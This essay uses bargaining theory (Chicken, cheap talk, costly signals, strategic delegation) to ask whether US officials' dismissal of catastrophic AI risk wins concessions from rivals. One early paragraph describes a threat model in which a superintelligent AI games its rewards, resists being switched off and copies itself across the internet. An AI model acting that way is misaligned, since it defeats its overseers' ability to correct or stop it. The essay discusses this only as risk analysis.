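# Do governments gain bargaining power by dismissing catastrophic AI risk?

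## The question, the game of Chicken and four explanations of dismissive talk

In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He also refused to sign the summit's final statement (Deseret News, 2025). By September 2026, President Donald Trump was calling the risks of AI a hoax (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026).

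Governments often play down dangers that will fall on others, such as a neighbour downstream or future taxpayers. But a catastrophe caused by advanced AI would harm Americans along with everyone else, so it is not obvious what an American government gains by dismissing the risk. A possible answer comes from bargaining theory. When two sides face a disaster that would ruin both, the side that seems less afraid can sometimes make the other give way. Professed indifference, meaning public statements that a catastrophe is unlikely, unimportant or no reason to slow down, might therefore give a government power over its rivals, whatever the speaker believes.

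Whether dismissive talk wins concessions is a separate question from whether the people who talk this way intend it to. A president who sincerely thinks the danger is nonsense may frighten a rival into caution without trying to, and even a skilled bluffer may fail to frighten anyone.

### A disaster that one state can cause for all

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or permanent loss of human control, through accident, misuse or the AI's own actions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) traces it to four sources: people who use AI to do harm, competition that pushes armies and companies to deploy unsafe systems, accidents inside the organisations that build them, and "rogue" systems that their makers cannot control.

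Loss of control is the least familiar of these. It means that at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control, according to the security association ASIS International, which draws on *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), an evidence review to which over 100 experts contributed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains how it could happen. Developers train AI with rewards that stand in for what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect them. A system far cleverer than people, with different goals from theirs, would have reason to stop anyone switching it off, since being switched off would defeat almost any goal it had. It could spread copies of itself through the internet.

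A runaway AI system or an engineered disease would not stay in the country that made it. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the omicron variant of COVID-19, which had infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection and sequencing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race between two states and treat uncontrolled AI as a "public cost" that threatens both the developer and its rival. Even if ten governments hold back, an eleventh that does not can expose them all to the consequences.

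A catastrophe need not harm every country equally. An AI-assisted attack on one country's power grid might kill many people there and few elsewhere. The bargaining argument concerns catastrophes that would devastate both sides.

### The game of Chicken

The standard model of a contest under shared danger is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and both get their worst result if neither does. In the AI version, swerving means accepting restraint in AI development while the other side races. In the table, higher numbers are better and state A's payoff comes first.

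| | State B restrains | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A restrains** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **State A races** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

If B restrains, A does better by racing (4 rather than 3). If B races, A does better by restraining (2 rather than 0). The game therefore has two stable outcomes in which each side makes a definite choice, and in both, one state races while the other restrains. The payoffs alone do not determine which state gets the 4.

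Now suppose that A's officials convince B's that they do not fear the crash and value it at 2.5, where B values it at 0. A state with those preferences races whatever B does, because 4 beats 3 if B swerves and 2.5 beats 2 if B races. B's officials can work this out, so they expect A to race and they swerve, since 2 beats 0. This works even if A's officials do not hold the view, as long as B's believe that they do. Georgiou (2015), in *Elements of Game Theory*, draws the odd conclusion that the most effective rational strategy in Chicken is to display an irrational commitment to lethal risk. He adds that refusing to play amounts to swerving, so a state with a determined opponent cannot opt out. Thomas Schelling's Cold War writing on threats and the later "madman theory" both start from this point.

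B does not have to be certain that A will race, either. If B's officials think A will race with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3 − *p* to B and racing is worth 4 − 4*p*, so B should choose restraint once *p* exceeds one third.

How much suspicion it takes to make B swerve depends on how much B fears the crash. If B values the crash at *c*, the threshold becomes 1/(3 − *c*). Georgiou's version of the table has a milder crash, worth 1, and there B holds out until *p* reaches one half. Once *c* reaches 2, B has no reason to swerve. The tactic therefore works only if B fears the crash, which is a problem for anyone who practises it by calling the danger imaginary. A driver can keep the pressure on by shouting "I don't care if we crash", but would lose that advantage by persuading the other driver that a crash would be harmless.

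The table also rests on two assumptions that may not fit AI. The first is that disaster happens only if both states race, because a state racing alone could take its time and stay fairly safe. The second is that a state does better by racing alone than under mutual restraint. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic test scenarios for AI models, pairs Chicken with brinkmanship but classes races for AI capability as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which both sides like mutual restraint best but each restrains itself only if it expects the other to. Feigning indifference would win nothing in the prisoner's dilemma and could do real harm in the trust dilemma, where the rival is looking for reassurance.

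### Four things that pass for dismissal

Critics and admirers of the American position tend to lump together four different things.

One is the claim that the catastrophe is improbable. Trump's "hoax" remark is an example, as is his statement a few days earlier that he had no concerns about AI extinction. Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, reported the earlier statement in a week when AI company staff, US lawmakers and the European Union were all calling for limits. But Trump also called himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, which implies that there is some risk to guard against.

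A speaker may instead acknowledge the danger but say that it matters less than losing to a rival. Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, is close to this view, though it doesn't mention catastrophe.

Rejecting international rules is different from dismissing the risk. GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) described Vance's Paris speech as putting innovation above regulation and international accords. A government can take that position even if it greatly fears AI, for instance because it expects other signatories to cheat.

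Lastly, a speaker can change the subject. Vance did this in Paris by shifting the focus from safety to "opportunity", but he also acknowledged near the end that not all safety concerns should be dropped, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

Only an official who claims that catastrophe is improbable, or that it matters less than defeat, resembles the driver who does not fear the crash. Suppose that a race without a disaster is worth 2.5 to each side and a catastrophe is worth −22.5. If the chance of catastrophe is one in ten, mutual racing has an expected value of 0.9 × 2.5 − 0.1 × 22.5 = 0, the figure in the table. An official who puts the chance at one in a hundred gets 2.25 instead, and keeps racing because swerving and being defeated by China is worth only 2. An official who accepts the one-in-ten estimate but rates that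 defeat at −1 instead of 2 also keeps racing, because 0 is more than −1.

Rejecting a treaty gives rivals no such information about what a government fears. It is closer to a move in the game of Chicken, like announcing that you will drive straight on, and rivals must guess the reason. Talk of opportunity gives them even less information.

### Four explanations

The first possible explanation is a bargaining feint. Officials fear a catastrophe more than they admit and hide the fear so that others will give way, which is feigned recklessness in the full sense. We would then expect a gap between what they say in public and what they say or do in private. We would also expect a demand, because a driver in Chicken wants the other car to turn. The Paris speech fits this second expectation badly. In *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, an opinion piece supporting the speech, Hodges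 (2025) read it as a notice to the European Union, the big technology companies and the Chinese Communist Party. But the message Hodges found in it for Europe was to worry less about safety. That may be hard bargaining over the regulation of American firms, but it is not an attempt to make Europe hold back its AI. A feint is still difficult to rule out, because officials who hid their fear well would leave little evidence of it.

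Sincere disbelief is a simpler explanation. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who have no concrete evidence or experience of superintelligent AI to dismiss it as science fiction. Disbelief can also come from distrust of the people giving the warning. Vance told the Paris audience that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the public or the incumbent would benefit. Researchers themselves disagree about the danger. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, so a politician who sides with the sceptics may be sincere. If politicians sincerely disbelieve, we should expect them to neglect precautions even where no rival is watching, and to change what they say if an accident or a private briefing shakes their disbelief.

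A third possibility is that governments are really concerned about the risk but fear losing the race more. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a situation in which Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe, but each fears even more that the other will get it first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players deciding when to deploy an AI system that might ruin everyone. If the rival deploys and fails, the player who waited is ruined too, so waiting gives no protection. The cost of ruin therefore cancels out when each player compares deploying with waiting, and only the prize for coming first affects the choice. Tan concludes that a bigger catastrophe does not deter the race once it has begun. Roussel and colleagues reach nearly the opposite result for the choice between racing and pausing.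 They find that a pause serves governments' own interest if they perceive a high enough cost of losing control.

Tan's argument can explain why a worried government races, but not why it would deny the danger when it could just as well acknowledge it and blame China for the rush. Evidence for this account would be officials who quietly take precautions while they race and who show interest in binding limits on both sides that each can verify.

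Dismissive talk may also be aimed at a domestic audience. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reported that Trump had recast the AI safety debate in starkly personal terms, and his talk of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres is the language of a domestic quarrel. Business liked the Paris speech, which Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, called a "much-needed paradigm shift". Investors, donors and the president's own supporters look like more likely targets than the median voter. In a Pew poll of February 2026, cited in the essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. If the talk is meant for a domestic audience, it should rise and fall with elections and fights over regulation, and soften when American officials meet Chinese ones in private.

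A government, or even one person, can have several of these motives at once. A president may not believe in the danger and may enjoy the applause for saying so, while advisers who do believe in it think a rival's alarm could be useful.

All four motives could produce the same sentence in a speech, so the words alone reveal little about the motive. They are cheap talk, statements that carry no penalty and bind no one. The audience, the timing and any accompanying demand are more informative. Conduct is better evidence still when it is a costly signal, an act too burdensome for a bluffer to copy. None of this shows whether the talk gained anything. Judging that requires game theory, to see when the tactic could work at all, then experiments and historical cases of leaders who seemed reckless, and finally the record of how China and America's allies responded. That record is hard to interpret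 because, even if Beijing does accept restraint, American bravado is only one possible cause. Xi Jinping has himself spoken of "loss of control" risks.

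## When seeming unafraid of disaster wins concessions in theory

A threat to cause a disaster is hard to believe when the disaster would also ruin the side making the threat. American strategists worked on this problem in the 1950s, once both superpowers had nuclear weapons, and some concluded that a leader could gain by seeming mad.

### The Cold War argument

Daniel Ellsberg, an economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, set out the argument in March 1959 in a Boston lecture called "The Political Uses of Madness". McManus (2019), in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, calls it the first and most complete account of the idea. In Ellsberg's argument, a blackmailer threatens war unless the victim meets a demand. The victim would rather give in than fight, but doesn't want to give in to a bluff. The outcome therefore depends on whether the victim believes the threat, and Ellsberg described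 two kinds of apparent madness that could make it believable.

A blackmailer can seem unpredictable, so that the victim thinks the blackmailer is "at least 1% likely to do anything". A 1% chance of war is enough to make the victim give in if war would be more than a hundred times as bad for the victim as giving in. A blackmailer can also seem to have unusual values. This blackmailer is consistent and calculates well, but seems entirely indifferent to the costs of war or unwilling to accept anything short of total victory. Professed indifference to an AI catastrophe looks more like these unusual values than like unpredictability.

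Ellsberg told McManus that he had meant the theory as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave, not as a recommendation. His companion lecture from the same month, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), listed appearing irrational as only one of four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would harm the blackmailer. He can also bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, or leave the victim unsure what would be rational.

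The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in a reprint of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, asks how a person can commit himself to an act that he would not want to carry out when the time came. He can try to persuade the other side that he would suffer little damage. Or he can pretend that "he himself erroneously believes his own costs to be small", which Schelling thought more interesting. A government that feared AI but publicly called the danger a hoax would be using almost exactly this second tactic.

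The difference between those two bluffs matters a great deal when the disaster is shared. In a nuclear crisis, a leader might claim that his own country had better shelters and would survive. With a runaway AI system or an engineered disease, he would more or less have to argue that everybody would be fine, which would calm the rival too. Pretending to be mistaken avoids this problem, because the rival can go on thinking that the disaster would be fatal and conclude that the leader is too foolish to see it.

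Schelling also saw that disbelief can work as a defence. A person who expects a threat may be able to prevent it by seeming too obstinate to heed it. Genuine ignorance or disbelief works best, because it is the most convincing. But he has to show it before the other side commits itself to the threat. After that, disbelief just means that both sides lose. A government might likewise dismiss AI risk to discourage others from pressing it to slow down, even if it doesn't expect anyone else to slow down.

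Herman Kahn, a physicist who left the RAND Corporation to set up the Hudson Institute, gave the best-known illustration of the idea. In *On Escalation* (1965) he compared nuclear crises to the teenage game of Chicken. His skilful player gets into the car drunk, wears very dark glasses and throws the steering wheel out of the window once the car is moving fast. If the other driver sees this, he has to swerve. Kahn also saw that the tactic can fail, because the other driver may not be looking or may have thrown out his own wheel. He called such tactics the "rationality of irrationality", according to a collection of quotations from the Hudson Institute.

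### Committed, irrational or unafraid

Kahn's driver commits himself by throwing away the steering wheel, since he then couldn't swerve even if he were sober and terrified. His drinking and dark glasses suggest that he is in no state to weigh the consequences. Both tactics differ from the case of a sober driver who can still steer but thinks the crash won't hurt much.

Commitment doesn't require deceit. Schelling imagines a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes a binding $5,000 bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000 he would now lose $2,000 overall, so he will walk away. The seller may know everything about him, including why he made the bet, and still has to take the $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling borrows a legal term to say that the buyer has left the seller with the "last clear chance" to reach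 a deal.

A president who calls AI risk a hoax can still sign a treaty about it days later, so professing indifference does not bind a government the way throwing out the steering wheel binds a driver in a game of chicken.

Schelling points out that irrationality can take many forms, including inconsistent values, bad calculation and an inability to take in messages. Some of these forms protect against threats. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), describes how British and American diplomats tried to frighten Mohammad Mossadegh, Iran's prime minister in the early 1950s. They apparently could not tell whether he understood them. But a leader who doesn't respond to consequences is also a poor partner in a bargain, because he might do anything, even after the other side has given way.

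An unafraid leader is more predictable than an irrational one. He drives straight on because he thinks that is his best option, and the rival can plan around it. McManus also distinguishes leaders who seem odd about one issue from those who seem odd about everything, and argues that the most useful reputation is for extreme preferences about a single issue. McManus's example is Hitler in the Sudetenland crisis of 1938, when foreign governments at first thought that his extreme views concerned only the unification of Germans. Khrushchev seemed irrational about one issue, Berlin, while Saddam Hussein seemed to have extreme preferences in general and Muammar al-Qaddafi seemed generally irrational. McManus uses the four cases only to show that the theory is plausible, since other factors also affected their outcomes.

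### Working through the bluff

A government would therefore like its rival to think it is unafraid, but it may not be able to create that impression by making speeches.

This example uses the payoffs from the Chicken table, which are 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for giving way and 0 for a crash. State A makes a speech, state B then chooses whether to race, and A chooses after seeing B's choice. A is one of two types, which differ in their preferences and are hidden from B. An ordinary A values the crash at 0, so it races only if B restrains itself. A reckless A values the crash at 2.5, so it always races.

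If B restrains, A will race whichever type it is, and B gets 2. If B races, an ordinary A backs down and B gets 4, but a reckless A races as well and B gets 0. Let *q* be the probability, in the view of B's officials, that A is reckless. Racing is then worth 4(1 − *q*) to B, and B should restrain only if *q* exceeds one half. (The threshold of one third in the earlier version came from letting both states choose at once, so that B's restraint had some chance of meeting restraint from A.)

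Now suppose that before the speech B puts the chance of a reckless A at 0.2. A reckless government will happily say that it doesn't fear the crash. Some share *m* of ordinary governments will say the same thing as a bluff. When B hears the statement, its estimate becomes

*q* = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8*m*).

| Share of ordinary governments that bluff (*m*) | B's estimate that A is reckless | B's best choice |
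|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Restrain |
| 0.10 | 0.71 | Restrain |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | Either |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | Race |
| 1 | 0.20 | Race |

The bluff works as long as fewer than a quarter of ordinary governments try it. But an ordinary government loses nothing by making the statement and gets 4 instead of 2 if it works, so every ordinary government has reason to make it. Once they all do, *m* is 1, and B's estimate returns to 0.2, where it was before anyone spoke. B races, and an ordinary A gives way and gets 2, as it would have if it had kept quiet.

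The bluffers can't agree among themselves to keep *m* low, either, since each would gain by breaking the agreement. They also hurt governments that really are reckless. A truly reckless A wants B to know it is reckless and back down, but B can't distinguish it from the bluffers, so B races and they crash.

The basic weakness of cheap talk between rivals is that both types of government want B to believe the same thing, so both say the same thing and B can't tell which type it faces.

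If B fears a crash enough, it will yield to even a very small chance that its opponent is reckless. Suppose B values the crash at *c* instead of 0. B should then restrain once *q* exceeds 2/(4 − *c*). At *c* = −6 the threshold is 0.2, so if the crash is any worse than that, B gives way on its initial suspicion alone. At *c* = −196 the threshold is 1%, which is Ellsberg's figure.

That suspicion still comes from something other than the speech, such as A's past conduct or its president's character, but the speech can help preserve it. Suppose B thinks a crash is bad enough to give way at a suspicion of 0.2, and A's president then admits to being terrified of a crash. No reckless government would want to say this, so B can take the admission at face value and race. An ordinary government in this position is therefore better off keeping up the dismissive talk.

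Bluffing works better in some formal models. McManus summarises one by Avidit Acharya and Edoardo Grillo (2015), in which a rational leader can sometimes do better by pretending to be crazy. But a crazy player in their model makes unreasonable offers and always picks the most aggressive option, so a leader who pretends to be one must do the same and accept the risk. McManus cautions that such results depend on narrow definitions of madness and on particular assumptions about how bargaining works.

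### Signals that cost something

If words alone can't convince B, a costly signal might. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds in 1997. A leader sinks costs by taking a loss up front, for instance by mobilising troops. He ties his hands by arranging to take a loss later, but only if he backs down.

Sinking costs is a poor way for A to show that it is unafraid here. If B believes the signal, an ordinary A gets 4 rather than 2, a gain of 2. A reckless A gets 4 rather than the 2.5 at which it values the crash, a gain of only 1.5. Because the ordinary A gains more from being believed, any sunk cost large enough to stop it from bluffing would also stop a reckless A from signaling. A government therefore can't prove that it is unafraid just by burning money.

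A needs an act that hurts a frightened government more than a reckless one, and the obvious candidate is exposure to the disaster itself. Suppose A does something with a probability *r* of setting off the crash immediately, and B gives way if A survives. An ordinary A then expects 4(1 − *r*), which beats the 2 it gets from giving way only if *r* is below one half. A reckless A expects 4 − 1.5*r*, which is better than 2.5 for any *r* below 1. So an act with slightly more than an even chance of disaster would show that A is reckless. If the crash is worth −196 to an ordinary government, a risk just over 1% is enough.

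*The Art of Commitment* describes this kind of brinkmanship with two people in a rowing boat. If one says he will tip the boat over and drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, so that it may tip over whether he wants it to or not, the other will take him more seriously. In AI, a government might rock the boat by visibly abandoning precautions that a frightened government would keep. This would be much better evidence of indifference than a speech, but it would also be much more dangerous.

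Tying hands works differently, because it changes what A wants to do when it has to choose. Suppose A's leader will suffer a penalty worth more than 2 for backing down. Giving way is then worth less than 0, so even an ordinary A prefers the crash, and B has to restrain. The penalty works like the house buyer's bet. Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying hands brings a greater risk of war.

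Schelling thought that public statements often make it hard for a leader to concede. Negotiators stir up opinion at home until it permits no concessions, and they can arrange for their critics to accuse them of appeasement whenever they yield. Dismissing AI risk could have the same effect, because a president who had called the risk a hoax would look foolish signing a treaty to limit it.

But the penalty for giving way must outweigh the difference between giving way and crashing. If a crash means mass death, it is hard to see how a week of bad press would do that. It could be enough for a leader who thinks a crash is very unlikely, but he isn't bluffing in the first place. A leader can also find a way out by announcing that circumstances have changed or that the treaty deals with something else, and Schelling advises the other side to help him find one.

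Seeming unafraid can also win concessions when the two sides deal with each other repeatedly. An insurance company will spend more fighting a small claim than the claim is worth, because it has thousands of other claimants to think about. The same reasoning can apply in Chicken. An ordinary A that races against a racing B loses 2 today, but if B gives way on the next two occasions as a result, A gains 4.

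This assumes that there will be a later dispute, but there would be none after human extinction. A would therefore have to earn its reputation for indifference in lesser disputes, over tariffs, alliances or regional crises, and B would have to conclude that a government careless about those is careless about everything. McManus expects that kind of general reputation to be less useful, and possibly harmful.

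A government may also be unable to seem unafraid of disaster. In 1959 Khrushchev told Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador to Moscow, that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically", and his colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling granted that the performance might intimidate somebody, but he doubted that the United States should rely on anything similar, since a government that has to appear responsible can hardly cultivate a reputation for impulsiveness on its gravest decisions.

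### Choosing a leader who does not care

Schelling observes that a true statement is easier to prove than a false one. A house buyer who wants the seller to believe he won't pay more than $16,000 should therefore make that true. A state that wants to look unafraid can similarly hand its decisions to somebody who is unafraid.

Governments have considered gaining leverage by giving decisions to people who seem less reluctant to risk disaster. *The Art of Commitment* mentions serious proposals in the 1960s to give German troops direct control of nuclear weapons. The reasoning was that the Germans would be less reluctant than the Americans to use them early in a war, and that the Soviets would know this. Sending a high-ranking officer to a crisis can also suggest that the decision now rests with someone less inhibited than the politicians at home.

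Economists call this strategic delegation, and the closest parallel to AI comes from work on pollution that crosses borders. In a 2005 model by Wolfgang Buchholz, Alexander Haupt and Wolfgang Peters, the citizens of two countries elect governments, which then negotiate an environmental treaty. A government that cares little about pollution loses little if the talks fail, so the other country has to offer it more to sign. A voter who cares about the environment can therefore gain by electing someone who cares less. But voters in the other country can work this out too. In the extreme case, both sides elect politicians who don't care about the environment at all, and the treaty they sign achieves nothing.

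The same thing happens with the Chicken payoffs. Suppose A's voters value the crash at 0 but elect a leader who values it at 2.5. The leader will race whatever B does, so B gives way and A's voters get 4. If B's voters elect a similar leader, both states race. Each leader gets an outcome he finds acceptable at 2.5, while the voters get the 0 they feared. The voters in both states are therefore still playing Chicken when they choose their leaders.

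Strategic delegation, in which backers choose a leader because he sincerely dismisses AI risk, makes it harder to tell strategy from belief. His private letters would match his speeches, so an investigator could not settle the question by studying his beliefs and would need to know why his backers chose him. If they chose him because of inflation or immigration and he also happened to think that AI risk was nonsense, there was no strategic delegation, although a rival would face the same opponent.

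Delegation has practical drawbacks as well. It works only if the people who delegated can't step in at the last moment. Schelling notes that the seller of the house could pay the third party to cancel the bet, and a rival government can bypass the leader by appealing to the legislature or waiting for the next election. Worse, the indifferent leader also appoints the people who run safety agencies and decides what precautions the army takes, so voters who wanted a fearless negotiator get a careless administrator too.

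### How the tactic goes wrong

The most obvious danger is that both sides try to seem unafraid. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by mail, each bound by an offer once they sign it. If their letters cross, they are committed to incompatible positions and neither can retreat. Two governments that each decide to look unafraid can get stuck in the same way, even if both are frightened.

Kahn thought that a side desperate to avoid any risk would get a very bad bargain, according to a 1965 review of *On Escalation* in The New York Review of Books. But he also warned that states which play Chicken repeatedly may well end up at war, because the danger comes to look less real than the prizes. Even if each confrontation carries only a 5% chance of war, the chance of at least one war passes 50% by the fourteenth confrontation.

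Even when only one side uses the tactic, it has to give the other a reason to back down. In Schelling's example, "One more step and I shoot" works only if it also means "and if you stop, I won't". Without that assurance, he points out, the other side has no choice to make. The Chicken table builds the assurance in by giving B a guaranteed payoff of 2 for restraint, whatever A is like. But the more careless A seems, the less B can rely on that payoff.

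Suppose a reckless A, racing alone, still has a probability *d* of causing the disaster, in which case B gets 0. B should then restrain only if *q* exceeds 1/(2 − *d*). When *d* is 0, the threshold is one half, as before. When *d* is one half, it rises to two thirds. When *d* is 1, no amount of recklessness by A will make B restrain, because restraint wouldn't prevent the disaster. A government that looks unafraid of disaster therefore also needs to look careful, and it is hard to convey both in a speech.

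A's chances also depend on whether it wants to stop B from starting something or to make B stop something it is already doing. Schelling calls the latter "compellence" and thinks it is harder. Such a demand needs a deadline and a clear statement of how much is enough. "Stay out of Berlin" is easy to understand, but "slow down your AI research" leaves open by how much and for how long. Complying is also more humiliating, because a state that shuts down a programme under pressure has visibly submitted, while one that never crossed a line can say it never wanted to. A government that only professes indifference to disaster doesn't tell its rival what to do, so a rival that wanted to give way might not know how.

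### One speech, several audiences

The argument so far assumes that only B is listening. In practice, a president's speech about AI also reaches allies, voters, investors and the engineers who build the systems. The economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that a second listener can make a speaker more believable, because a lie that would help with one audience may hurt with the other. But a second listener can also make it impossible to believe someone in public who would have been honest with one listener in private.

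If a speech dismissing AI risk is popular with a leader's supporters, he has reason to give it whether or not it influences the rival. The rival's officials know this, so they have a second explanation for the speech and even less reason to treat it as evidence of what he would do in a crisis. They can learn less from it the more popular it is at home.

A rival can learn from an unpopular speech dismissing catastrophic AI risk only if the speech loses more votes for governments that are bluffing than for those that are sincerely unafraid. If every government loses the same number of votes, the loss is a sunk cost, and it won't single out the sincere governments because bluffers have more to gain. Bluffers could lose more votes if frightened governments tend to have frightened voters, who would punish a dismissive speech severely, while fearless governments have relaxed ones.

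A speech that makes a rival cautious may also convince an ally that its protector would drag it into a catastrophe, and the ally may start to look for protection elsewhere. Officials at home may take the speech literally too, and relax precautions that the president privately wanted to keep. The president could tell allies and officials in confidence that he doesn't mean it, but the more people he tells, the more likely the rival is to find out.

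## Whether the AI race is a game in which the tactic can work

Seeming unafraid can win concessions if the AI race is a game of Chicken, in which a state does best to hold back when it expects its rival to race. In a trust game, a state with that expectation would race too, so a government that convinced its rival it was reckless would push the rival to race.

### One belief in three games

Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each state and a mutual race is worth 2. If only one state races, it wins and gets 3, while the state that held back gets 0. Each state would then prefer mutual restraint to winning a race.

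State B again moves first, and *q* is again its estimate of the chance that state A is reckless and will race whatever B does. An ordinary A copies B, because it gets 4 rather than 3 by restraining itself when B does, and 2 rather than 0 by racing when B races. B therefore gets 2 for sure if it races and an expected 4(1 − *q*) if it restrains itself, so it restrains itself only if *q* is below one half.

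Now A's president calls the danger a hoax. B's estimate of *q* rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so B races. If A is actually an ordinary government, it has to race too, and both get 2 instead of 4.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the speech makes no difference. Suppose racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2, and restraint against a racer 1. Both types of A race whatever B does, so B gets 1 from restraint and 2 from racing, and it races whatever the value of *q*.

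| Game | B thinks A is probably ordinary (*q* = 0.2) | B thinks A is probably reckless (*q* = 0.8) | What an ordinary A gains by seeming reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | B races, A gets 2 | B restrains itself, A gets 4 | 2 |
| Trust game | B restrains itself, A gets 4 | B races, A gets 2 | −2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | B races, A gets 2 | B races, A gets 2 | 0 |

A boast does harm in the trust game, and it is also easier to believe there than in Chicken, because an ordinary government would lose by bluffing. B's officials may still suspect that the president was trying to please voters at home, but they have no reason to suspect a bluff aimed at them.

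In a trust game, B should distrust reassurance. On these payoffs, a government that intends to race gets 3 if B holds back and only 2 if B doesn't, so it will promise to be careful even though it doesn't intend to be. Patell and Guest (2026) run into this problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive government could make that promise, wait until it had an overwhelming advantage and then break it. Even if the government is honest, its successor may not be. So a president who has accidentally frightened a rival can't easily reassure it with a second speech.

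If the two states expect to face the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each can hold back on condition that the other does, and threaten to race permanently if the other cheats. But the threat works only if B thinks that A would otherwise restrain itself. If A seems bound to race anyway, the threat gives B no reason to hold back, and dismissive talk does the same damage as in the trust game.

### A disaster that cancels out

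*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a state's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses to improve safety loses security if its rival carries on. The paper leaves catastrophe out of the formula on the grounds that defeat is an immediate danger and misaligned AI a prospective one. This more or less assumes that the tactic can't work, because no government can gain by pretending to ignore the catastrophe if all of them really do ignore it.

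Tan does include the catastrophe, and the algebra shows why its size doesn't affect when states deploy. In the simplest version of this model, the first state to deploy an advanced AI system takes the whole prize. Let *V* be the value of a system that works, π the probability that it is safe, *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each state, and *I* what the deploying state has to invest. That state can expect

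π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*.

If its rival deploys instead, it wins nothing but suffers the same disaster, so it can expect

−(1 − π)*D*.

A state is indifferent between going first and coming second when these two amounts are equal. The disaster term appears in both, so it cancels and leaves *V* = *I*/π.

If *I* is 1 and π is one half, each state deploys as soon as *V* reaches 2, whether *D* is 10 or 10,000. A state with no rival to beat would wait until *V* reached 2 + *D*, or 102 if *D* is 100. Tan calls the range between these thresholds, which widens as the disaster gets worse, the "suicide region", because states there deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

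If Tan is right, B would learn nothing useful from its rival's professed indifference to the disaster, because a terrified government would deploy at the same moment as an unconcerned one. B's own fear would not make it hold back either.

The probability of a disaster doesn't cancel in the same way. A government that thinks its system is certain to be safe sets π at 1 and deploys when *V* reaches 1 instead of 2. A rival can therefore infer that a government may deploy early if it says a disaster won't happen, but not if it says a disaster wouldn't matter.

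Talk that makes A look careless could also speed B up. Tan considers a state that thinks its rival's safety work is worse than its own. For that state, coming second means a bigger risk of disaster as well as defeat, and its threshold falls to

(*I* − *D*(π<sub>self</sub> − π<sub>rival</sub>))/π<sub>self</sub>.

Suppose B thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and A's has a 45% chance. With *D* at 10, B's threshold drops from 2 to 1. With *D* at 20, it drops to zero, and B deploys at once. B's fear of disaster, which would make it give way in Chicken, here makes it rush to deploy before a rival it considers reckless.

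Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation reach a different result for the period before a race begins, according to Tan. They also start from a prisoner's dilemma, but in their model mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of coming first. It then becomes a coordination game, like the trust game.

### Four worlds and no Chicken

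In Roussel and colleagues' model, the harm a catastrophe would do determines which game the states are playing. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause to make their work safe. A state that pauses slows down but can still win. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat by a bitter rival is worth 0, and *C* is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale.

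For two evenly matched states and a fairly predictable technology, Roussel and colleagues' formulas give two thresholds for *C*, which separate three worlds. Below about 1.6, both states race (Preemption). Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it expects the other to (Trust). Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). A fourth world, Subversion, can arise when one state is well ahead. The leader can then risk pausing, while the laggard sees cutting corners as its only chance of winning. For a leader that would win 88% of the time on equal terms, this happens when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

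| World | What the states do | Effect on B if A seems unafraid |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | None, since B races anyway |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to | Harmful, since B now races |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | None between equals, but harmful if A is well ahead |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | None, since neither changes course |

The exception in Safe Harmony matters for the United States, which has the most advanced AI companies. Over a wide range of costs, from about 3.6 to 16, a laggard facing the 88% leader pauses only because it expects the leader to pause. A leader that talked as if it would race could therefore end the laggard's pause.

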